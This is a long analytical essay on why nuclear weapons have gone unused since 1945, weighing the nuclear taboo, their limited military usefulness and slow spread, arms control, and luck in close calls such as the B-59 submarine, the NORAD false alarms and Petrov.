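No norm against using nuclear weapons existed in August 1945. About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed soon after the war approved of the atomic bombings, and most officials saw them as an extension of the firebombing of German and Japanese cities. But the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered a halt to further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". In 1946 he gave control of the bombs to a civilian agency instead of the military. The United Nations also helped set them apart from conventional weapons in 1948, when one of its commissions grouped them with chemical and biological weapons as "weapons of mass destruction".

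President Eisenhower's government tried to reverse this. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, complained in 1953 of a "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. A policy paper that October declared nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". NATO agreed in December 1954 to plan for using tactical nuclear weapons first against a conventional Soviet attack. The following March, Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". The armed forces built nuclear weapons into their plans, but the effort to win over the public failed.

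Fallout was one of the main reasons a norm against using nuclear weapons developed. By 1953 researchers had found radioactive strontium in milk, and in March 1954 the Bravo test contaminated Rongelap Atoll and the Japanese fishing boat Lucky Dragon. Many people who had thought of the bomb as a very large explosive began to think of it as a poison that could reach their own children. American officials had feared the comparison to poison since 1945, when the army tried to play down reports of radiation sickness in Japan. Protest movements spread across North America, western Europe and Japan, and the physician Albert Schweitzer appealed by radio for an end to the tests.

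The Soviet Union had a bigger conventional army than the United States, so it encouraged the protests because a ban on nuclear weapons would have hurt the United States more. In 1950 a communist-led peace council organised a petition to ban the bomb that gathered about 500 million signatures. Tannenwald accepts that propaganda played a part but thinks it succeeded because so many people in the West and in poorer countries already disliked the weapons.

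By 1958 Eisenhower was telling Dulles that perhaps two thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed U.S. nuclear policy. According to *Seven decades after Hiroshima, is there still a nuclear taboo?* (Burr and Kimball, 2015), he also told the British foreign secretary that using nuclear weapons meant that "you cross a completely different line." The nuclear powers suspended testing that year, and in 1963 they signed the treaty against atmospheric tests. Tannenwald says countries had never before banned the testing of a weapon.

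After that, the habit of not using the weapons became a reason not to use them. President Johnson said in September 1964 that "for 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another." Schelling took this to mean that the United States had built up an investment in non-use, which a single explosion would destroy. The United States also began to accept formal limits, promising in 1978 not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had agreed by treaty not to build them.

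None of this was inevitable. Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might never have developed.

### The 2017 treaty

For decades no treaty banned the use of nuclear weapons everywhere. The World Court advised in 1996 that using them would generally be illegal, but could not decide whether this held for a country whose survival was at stake. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons removes that exception for its members. They may not make, test, own, use or threaten to use the weapons in any circumstances, and they must help people harmed by past use or tests. At the United Nations, 122 countries voted for the treaty in July 2017. It came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined.

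Survivors of the atomic bombings had campaigned for such a ban for most of their lives. In *Nobel Lecture*, delivered when the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons accepted the Nobel Peace Prize, Thurlow (2017) said of the survivors, "We were not content to be victims." The campaign's director, Fihn (2017), said that the movement was "reshaping international law".

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, so its ban on use doesn't bind any country that has the weapons. Its supporters hope it will make the weapons more shameful even for governments that reject it. They have some grounds for this, since protesters and weaker countries helped create the norm against use in the 1950s, despite US opposition. But the number of warheads available for use rose in 2025, so any effect on the nuclear powers' policies is hard to see so far.

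### Public morality and private records

A sceptic can reply that leaders like to sound moral. A president who held back because the bomb was unsuitable, or because an ally objected, might later claim moral reasons. Public speeches and memoirs are therefore weak evidence of a norm, and so is Rusk's remark about the mark of Cain.

Tannenwald answers by citing records of secret 1953 meetings in which Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed using atomic weapons to end the Korean War. On 31 March Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on the weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". The government kept those words secret until December 1996. They are hard to dismiss as posturing, because Dulles was speaking in private and disliked the restraint he described.

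The records show that public opinion restrained the two men, but not that they shared it. In that respect the records support Paul's account at least as well as Tannenwald's. It is also unclear how strong the restraint was. In May 1953 the council approved a contingency plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks broke down. The Chinese agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan.

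Personal conviction is more evident in the 1960s. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later said he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, which contradicted the policy he defended in public. A nuclear option was listed in a 1967 internal memo on ways to speed up the war in Vietnam, but was described there as "virtually unthinkable". President Nixon had fewer scruples. When he suggested using a nuclear bomb in a taped conversation in 1972, Henry Kissinger seemed to reply, according to Burr and Kimball, that Nixon would not do it anyway.

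Almost all of this evidence is American, and an elected government with many allies has unusual reasons to worry about public opinion. From the 1960s, the Soviet Union spent heavily on conventional forces for Europe, which Schelling read as a sign that it too wanted to keep any war there non-nuclear. Tannenwald agrees, but notes that Soviet leaders were at least partly trying to save their country from destruction. The historian Avner Cohen found that moral reluctance as well as prudence restrained Israeli leaders in the 1967 and 1973 wars. For Russia, China, Pakistan and North Korea, historians have no comparable records of what leaders said about the bomb in private.

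## The third explanation: few military uses and few possessors

Nuclear weapons have seldom been the best tool for the wars that countries fought, and only ten countries have ever built them. These two facts, rather than fear or conscience, may explain much of the record of non-use. This explanation fits the slow spread of the weapons well. It also fits recent decades, when precise conventional weapons took over many of their tasks. It fits the 1950s less well, and it does not easily account for the money that nine governments still spend on their arsenals.

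### Mueller's argument

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Mueller accepts that a nuclear war would be dreadful but denies that fear of it was needed to prevent a third world war. He gives four other reasons for the peace. People remembered the Second World War. The United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries able to start another, had both won the last one and were fairly content with the result. Soviet doctrine emphasized revolution and subversion over invading strong countries. And both sides believed that a small war between them could easily grow into a huge one.

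Mueller also thinks that American industry was a deterrent even without nuclear weapons. During the Second World War the United States sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, along with more than half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier. If Stalin had overrun western Europe, he could not have stopped the Americans from rearming at their own pace and coming back, as they did against Japan. Mueller compares a conventional world war to a jump from the fifth floor and a nuclear one to a jump from the fiftieth. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both.

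Mueller argues that the peace continues a trend older than the bomb. The Netherlands gave up great-power wars in 1713 and Sweden in 1721. Before 1914 many prominent Europeans thought war was healthy or noble. The First World War changed most of their minds, and Mueller suggests that Hitler was almost the only person in Europe still willing to risk another total war. Between 1945 and 1988 the 48 richest countries hardly fought one another, and the bomb had little to do with the peace between pairs such as Spain and Italy. Mueller concluded that the bomb had made little difference except to "our way of talking, gesturing, and spending money".

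*Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* replies that nobody can prove or disprove this, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without the bomb. It adds that a leader planning a conventional war can always hope to surprise the enemy with a cunning strategy, whereas nuclear weapons left no doubt about what would happen. The 1930s support this reply, since Europeans' horror at the memory of the First World War did not stop Hitler. Mueller admits that nuclear weapons might help against a leader like that, and calls them extra insurance against an unlikely disaster.

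Events since 1988 have also gone against the trend. SIPRI (2026) counts six armed conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and estimates more than 78,000 deaths in Ukraine that year. No war has matched the scale of the Second World War, but Mueller's claim that major war is "obsolescent" now looks less secure.

Even if Mueller is right, he mainly explains why the superpowers never fought each other. The United States did fight in Korea and Vietnam, but it did not use the bomb in either war, which needs another explanation.

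### A poor tool for most wars

One possible reason is that the bomb would not have helped much. In *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018), Mueller argues that conventional weapons can attack nearly every military target just as effectively. Nuclear weapons suit large, concentrated targets such as ports, airfields and massed armies, and guerrillas offer none of these. In a 1967 study for the Pentagon, the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg and two colleagues estimated that replacing the existing bombing of North Vietnam would take about 3,000 tactical nuclear weapons a year. They also warned that if the enemy obtained such weapons, crowded American bases would be much better targets than anything the enemy had.

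Colin Powell, the top American officer during the 1991 war with Iraq, reached a similar conclusion after the defence secretary asked for a study of nuclear options. Powell's staff found that seriously damaging a single armoured division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of small warheads.

A nuclear attack can also harm the country that launches it. Governments often go to war for land, and fallout from a ground burst can contaminate that land and perhaps the attacker's own troops. An air burst would still destroy the city the attacker wanted to capture. China would have this problem in Taiwan, which it regards as its own territory. These harms matter much less to a government that is fighting for survival or wants revenge.

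Better aim has removed much of the remaining need for nuclear weapons. The radius of a given level of blast grows with the cube root of the yield, so a missile that misses by a tenth of the distance needs about a thousandth of the yield. If destroying a building takes a megaton at 1,000 metres, it takes a kiloton at 100 metres and a ton of TNT at 10 metres, which an ordinary bomb can carry. Early long-range missiles often missed by a kilometre or more, while good guided bombs land within a few metres.

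According to SIPRI, armed forces now use precision weapons routinely. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with more than 100 drones it had smuggled into Russia. The attack reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including around a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. During the Cold War, planners would have assigned nuclear warheads to bomber bases deep inside Russia.

Nuclear weapons are still better than conventional ones for a few tasks, such as destroying deeply buried bunkers or killing a whole city's population within minutes. Deterrence relies on the threat to cities, so nuclear weapons can be worth owning even if firing them would be nearly useless.

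The argument that nuclear weapons have few military uses is much weaker for the early Cold War. Bombers were inaccurate, Eisenhower's government saw nuclear weapons as a cheap substitute for a large army, and some officers found targets for them in Korea. The lack of practical military uses probably restrained the United States more in 1991 than in 1953.

### Why bomb material is hard to make

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, while most uranium bombs use material that is around 90 per cent uranium-235. The rest of natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically and weighs only about 1 per cent more. The usual way to separate the two is to turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which push the heavier atoms outwards. Each centrifuge separates them only slightly, so a plant links thousands together.

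The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. By the standard formula for enrichment, producing that much takes about six tons of natural uranium and five or six thousand centrifuges of the first type Iran installed, running for a year. More advanced centrifuges are faster but harder to build.

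Making plutonium requires a reactor and a chemical plant that dissolves the intensely radioactive used fuel behind thick shielding. Satellites can detect the reactor's heat, and the chemical plant releases a radioactive gas that instruments can detect downwind. A centrifuge hall is easier to hide, but purchases of the special metals and electronics it needs can be traced. Making the material also accounts for most of the cost. The wartime American bomb project spent more than four fifths of its budget on fissile material and about 4 per cent on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs.

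A determined industrial country could do all of this. SIPRI considers that every state with a civilian nuclear industry is capable of producing fissile material. Enriching uranium to about 4 per cent, the level power reactors use, takes about three quarters of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. But a government cannot easily finish quickly and unnoticed, so its rivals have time to bargain, impose sanctions or attack.

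The countries that already have arsenals are not limited by a shortage of fissile material. SIPRI estimates that 1,100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 140 tonnes of plutonium are in weapons or available for them. At the IAEA's figures of 25 kilograms of uranium or 8 of plutonium per bomb, that is enough for about 60,000 bombs.

The difficulty is much greater for terrorists. Mueller points out that a group would have to obtain guarded material, trust foreign criminals, run a skilled workshop and move an untested bomb into place, all without being caught. If a plot had ten such steps and a 70 per cent chance of success at each, it would succeed about 3 per cent of the time.

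### Kennedy's forecast

President Kennedy said at a press conference on 21 March 1963 that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He also spoke of a future president facing as many as 25. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, after India's first test, and there are nine today.

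Kennedy's forecast was too pessimistic, but he qualified it with "unless we are successful" and was arguing for a test ban. The forecast may have failed because governments heeded such warnings, or because few of them wanted the bomb. Mueller prefers the second explanation. Dozens of technically advanced countries considered building nuclear weapons, but most decided that they were expensive, difficult to make and likely to provoke others. The weapons did not bring much prestige either. Mueller asks whether China's standing rose when it tested a bomb or when its economy grew.

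*Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)*, a blog post about Mueller's book, agrees that the low military value of nuclear weapons did much to slow their spread, but suggests that Mueller somewhat underrates the effect of controls. That seems right, because controls work partly by making a weapon of doubtful value even more expensive.

### What keeps the number down

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to build any, and in return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The treaty's main benefit is that a country has less reason to build a bomb if its neighbours have promised not to. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003,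 which the treaty allows at three months' notice.

Inspections make those promises easier to believe. IAEA inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. They missed a secret Iraqi programme in the 1980s because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared, so since 1997 the agency has asked members to accept wider access. Inspectors cannot stop a government from building a bomb, but they can warn other countries. The world can easily lose that warning. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites to prevent a bomb, and according to SIPRI the attacks ended the IAEA's continuous monitoring there.

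Alliances reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built them, but relied on American protection instead. South Korea did start a secret programme in the early 1970s, but largely gave it up after Washington made clear that continuing would put the alliance at risk. SIPRI thinks American promises to defend allies are becoming less credible, which could revive this demand.

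Export controls mostly delay the spread of nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they should not sell without safeguards. Determined buyers have found ways around the rules. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan bought centrifuge parts from European companies and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

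South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It secretly made six uranium bombs, starting in the late 1970s. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction around 1990, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. By then Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. It may also have been reluctant to leave the bombs to a black majority government. Inspectors later confirmed that the weapons were gone.

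Ukraine's experience is more discouraging. It inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads in 1991, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. By 1996 it had sent them all to Russia in return for compensation and a promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Keeping the warheads would have been expensive and might have provoked an earlier crisis. Still, other governments may now be less willing to give up nuclear weapons in return for security promises.

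### Test bans and arms reductions

Agreements between nuclear powers have usually limited one activity and left others alone.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests and the size of arsenals |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
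| START, 1991 | Long-range forces, to 6,000 counted warheads each | Short-range and stored warheads |
| Test ban, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Computer simulations, and experiments without a self-sustaining chain reaction |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, to 1,550 each | Short-range and stored warheads, and other countries |

The 1963 test ban ended most of the fallout but did not slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground. The 1996 ban would do more to stop countries developing advanced weapons than to stop them building a first bomb. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design, and South Africa built its bombs without a confirmed test. Small, powerful fusion warheads are much harder to trust without testing.

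World stockpiles have shrunk by more than four fifths since their peak, largely because the Cold War ended and both sides had far more weapons than they could use. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty. Better conventional weapons made these easier to give up. In 1988 Mueller expected the arms race to fade through "atrophy born of boredom". He was partly right, but the collapse of the Soviet Union also helped end it. Arms control treaties added inspections and agreed numbers, so each side could see that the other was cutting.

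New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026. It had capped less than a third of either country's total stock, but it also provided for data exchanges and inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits while the two countries negotiated. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a new kind of agreement that included China. In September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

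On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and accepted no limits. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) note in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted formal talks because its arsenal is far smaller. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds yet for early three-way disarmament talks, according to *Рябков* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the United States has also been asking China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Such visits might build some trust but would not cap either arsenal.

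### The dispute over testing

The 1996 test ban has 188 signatures but is not in force, because it lacks nine of the ratifications it requires. The missing countries include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most nuclear powers have observed the ban anyway. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only country known to have tested since, most recently in 2017.

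In late October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or only missile flights. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests American warheads, and that later statements by senior officials did not settle the question. According to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny.

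In early 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Monitoring stations may be unable to tell a tiny nuclear blast from a chemical explosion or an earthquake. Inspectors could look for evidence on the ground, but they have no right to do so until the test-ban treaty comes into force.

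A country can also muffle a test by carrying it out in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock that reaches the surrounding rock. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise such tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, and it would probably be worse off if countries resumed testing. Experts told Defense News that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up (Losey, *Experts*, 2025). The United States already has data from more than 1,000 tests, while China has carried out about 45.

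### Why states still pay

The nine nuclear-armed states spent about 100 billion dollars on nuclear weapons in 2024, which is odd if the weapons have so few uses. Mueller estimates that the United States alone spent five to ten trillion dollars on its arsenal during the Cold War, and thinks governments wanted national pride and protection against exaggerated dangers.

Pride and habit probably explain some of the spending. Weapons programmes also provide jobs, and no leader wants to have given up the bomb just before a war. But it is hard to believe that nine very different governments, including North Korea's, which is poor, have all wasted their money. A simpler explanation is that they value the weapons for deterrence and do not expect to fire them.

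Nuclear weapons are also a small part of total military spending. SIPRI puts world military spending at 2.9 trillion dollars in 2025, and nuclear weapons account for roughly 3 or 4 per cent of that. In the United States, their share was close to 30 per cent between 1940 and 1996 and is now somewhat more than 5 per cent, although the older figure covers a wider range of costs. Governments evidently still want nuclear weapons, but they buy other weapons for the wars they expect to fight.

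## The fourth explanation: luck

A government that keeps nuclear weapons only to deter others can still fire them by mistake. People who explain non-use by luck accept that fear, scruples and better conventional weapons all held leaders back, but argue that none of these guaranteed non-use. In several close calls, they say, the outcome depended on things nobody had planned, such as who happened to be standing nearby. The evidence is strong for one incident in 1962 and weaker for the famous false alarms that came later. Statistics help only a little, because 81 years without nuclear use would be likely if the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent and unsurprising if it were 1 per cent.

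### A submarine near Cuba

On 14 October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missile bases in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade eight days later. The crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders were frightened of nuclear war, and deterrence theorists count the outcome as a success. But neither leader controlled everything his forces did, and the Americans who wanted to invade did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons.

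They also did not know that four Soviet diesel submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American ships caught up with one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but the submarine captains later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

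Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, thought the crew were about to die. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes nearly flat batteries, temperatures of 45 to 50 °C and men fainting in the bad air. After about four hours of explosions, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow by radio and ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo, shouting that the war might already have started. He then talked to Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and to the political officer, and decided to surface instead.

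A later reconstruction by the National Security Archive (2022) places the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced that night. American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights and fired their cannon. Savitsky believed he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and for torpedo number one, which had the nuclear warhead. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

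Savitsky may have lost his temper twice, or one of these accounts may be wrong. They all rest on memories that the submariners kept secret for more than 30 years. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov described the searchlights and more than 300 cannon shells, but he said only that the captain could have ordered a dive, and left out his own part. In a popular version, which Michael Krepon repeats for Arms Control Wonk, three officers voted on whether to fire and only Arkhipov voted no. Neither Orlov's account nor the archive's reconstruction includes a vote.

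B-59 was only three steps from using its nuclear weapon: the order had to get below, the torpedo crew had to prepare and load the weapon, and someone had to fire it at a ship. Nobody outside the submarine could have stopped the crew. The captains apparently had spoken instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull. That had not happened, but a captain who dived believing he was at war might not have waited for it.

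Without Arkhipov, the record of non-use would probably have ended that night. Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, said in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. That goes a little too far, because Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond to the loss of American ships. The American crews did not know what B-59 carried, so deterrence could not have made them more careful around it.

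Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, was to warn them of an imminent Soviet attack by telephoning twice, a minute apart, and blowing three short breaths into the receiver each time. The calls came in November, after Penkovsky's arrest, according to Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016). Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, guessed that something was wrong and did not pass on the warning.

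### The American false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack. Software for testing the system had somehow fed a simulated attack into the live display. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles.

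Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that within a minute officers at the other two centres noticed signs that the attack was not real. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and detected nothing. The warning satellites detected nothing either. Senior officers held an emergency conference and concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm was false.

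Retaliation would have required at least four more steps. The officers would have had to believe the warning and call a higher conference that included the president, Carter would have had to order retaliation, the military would have had to send out the order, and the crews would have had to obey it. None of these steps happened, and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Ten fighters did take off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not on board.

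Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, told a more frightening story, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces. In the middle of the night, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone that 250 missiles were on their way, and then in a second call that there were 2,200. He was about to call the president when he heard in a third call that it was a false alarm. The archive dates this to 9 November 1979, but that alarm happened in the daytime. The story fits 3 June 1980 better, when at about half past two in the morning screens at Strategic Air Command showed 200 missiles and then 2,020.

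A faulty 46-cent chip caused the 1980 alarm by replacing some of the zeros in routine messages about missile launches with 2s. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft and started the engines. The alert lasted 33 minutes, although the satellites and radars never showed an attack. Three days later, while technicians were trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers came back and the bomber crews started their engines again. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated fault might one day cause another false alert, but he was confident that people would catch it.

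Such alarms were fairly common. In October 1979, a month before the NORAD test error, William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, got a call at four in the morning about a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom recalls wondering how to spend the four or five minutes left. American command centres then held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about signals that might be missiles, and fewer than 100 of those signals looked like a possible threat to North America.

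This may be reassuring, because officers who check warnings every day should be good at it. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, drew the opposite conclusion and complained of "complacency". Scott Sagan points out that the same error would have been more dangerous during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment. During such a test, the satellites would have shown real launches, and the contradiction that exposed the error would have been much less obvious.

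### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The best-known false alarm happened in a bunker south of Moscow, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Relations between the superpowers were very bad. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, point to American missiles about to arrive in Europe and preparations for a big NATO exercise. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people.

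Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov decided the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that the United States would have started a war with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

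Petrov probably reported the alarm to his superiors and told them it was false, though Krepon writes that he chose not to notify them. Either way, he could not have hidden the alarm, because the system automatically sent its warnings up the chain of command. His judgement mattered because the officers above him had to decide how seriously to take the warning.

A launch would have required about four more steps after the warning appeared on Petrov's screen. Officers at a higher command centre would have had to accept the warning although the radars did not confirm it. The general staff would have had to take it to the country's leaders, the leaders to order an attack, and missile crews to carry it out. The leaders might also have waited for the first warheads to land. The United States had plans to launch its missiles on warning, but it is much less clear that the Soviet Union would have.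 Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but he was probably not the last person who could have prevented a war.

The 1995 alarm went further up the chain of command. On 25 January a Norwegian and American team launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a large rocket climbing from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines patrolled. A single missile from there could have been meant to explode high up and blind the radars at the start of an attack. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

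Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to the military command, for the first time. If his story is accurate, the warning had already reached him and only three steps remained. He would have had to order a launch, the general staff would have had to transmit the order, and the crews would have had to fire. But ordering a launch would have been a very big step, because Russia and the United States were on good terms and nothing else suggested an attack. Some specialists also think Yeltsin made the episode sound more dramatic than it was.

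### Luck or good safeguards

Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, thinks luck was decisive and that governments have refused to learn this. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) argues that confidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, because people who feel in control take more risks. Pelopidas also rejects the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into being careful. The main example is France, whose experts drew few worrying lessons from the Cuban crisis. In a 2014 report that Pelopidas co-wrote, Chatham House concluded that individual decisions had repeatedly prevented disaster.

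Bruno Tertrais, another French analyst, reached the opposite conclusion in 2017 after reviewing several dozen crises and technical incidents. Tertrais holds that none of them came close to nuclear war, and that prudent leaders and well-designed safeguards are enough to explain why. On this view, Petrov and the officers at NORAD questioned the machines' warnings because their governments had put trained people there to do so, not because of luck. Similarly, the historian Francis Gavin (2020) suggests in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

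The two sides disagree partly about how to count the remaining steps. Suppose an error has to get past four people, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing to stop it. If they judge independently, the error gets past all four once in 10,000 times. But people who look at the same false display, in the same tense week, are likely to make the same mistake. If the first person still has a 10 per cent chance of failing, but each of the others has a 50 per cent chance once the person before has failed, the error gets past all four 1.25 per cent of the time, or 125 times as often. Tertrais's case is strongest where the checks were independent, as in 1979, when radars and satellites contradicted the computer.

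B-59 is the hardest incident for Tertrais to explain. The navy had not put Arkhipov on the submarine to restrain its captain, though he could be called a safeguard because he was a senior officer who did his job. He was aboard because the brigade's staff had to travel on one of the four submarines. On the other three, the captain would have had to calm down without him. The man blocking the stairway was certainly not a safeguard. Even so, no document shows that Savitsky would have fired the torpedo if he had got below.

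Accidents with the weapons themselves raise the same question. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs of nearly four megatons each broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to Krepon, five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed. The sixth held, which shows that fitting six was sensible, but also that the other five were worse than their designers thought. An explosion there could have been mistaken for the start of a war, even though it would not have counted as use in war.

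Nobody knows how many close calls there have been. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* lists twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or might have considered it, and thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised explosions. Bennett treats such lists as a minimum because governments keep many incidents secret. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have revealed almost nothing about such incidents.

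The number of close calls matters less than how dangerous each one was. If there were 20 serious ones, each with a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, the world had an 82 per cent chance of getting through them all, and luck explains little. At 10 per cent each, that chance falls to 12 per cent, and luck explains a great deal. The documents are not enough to choose confidently between 1 and 10 per cent. Luck and fear of war can also work together, as a 2009 UN Chronicle article crediting both suggests. Fear made people look for reasons to disbelieve a warning, and they were lucky that such reasons existed.

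### What 81 years can tell us

Another approach is to ignore the incidents and look only at the record. If the chance of nuclear use is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of 81 years without any is (1 − p)⁸¹. For a risk of 1 per cent a year, that is 44 per cent.

| Chance of use each year | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of at least one use in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
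| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3% | 8% | 78% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 85% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99% |

The record is therefore good evidence against very high risks. If the risk had been 10 per cent a year, the world would have had about one chance in 5,000 of getting this far. Statisticians often reject any value that would have made the result less than 5 per cent likely, and by that standard the yearly risk was no more than about 3.7 per cent. Dividing three by the number of years gives roughly the same figure.

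But the record is weak evidence about lower risks. A record of no nuclear use is only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent as it is if the risk is 1 per cent. Yet the chance of nuclear use in the next 50 years is about 5 per cent at the lower risk and about 40 per cent at the higher one.

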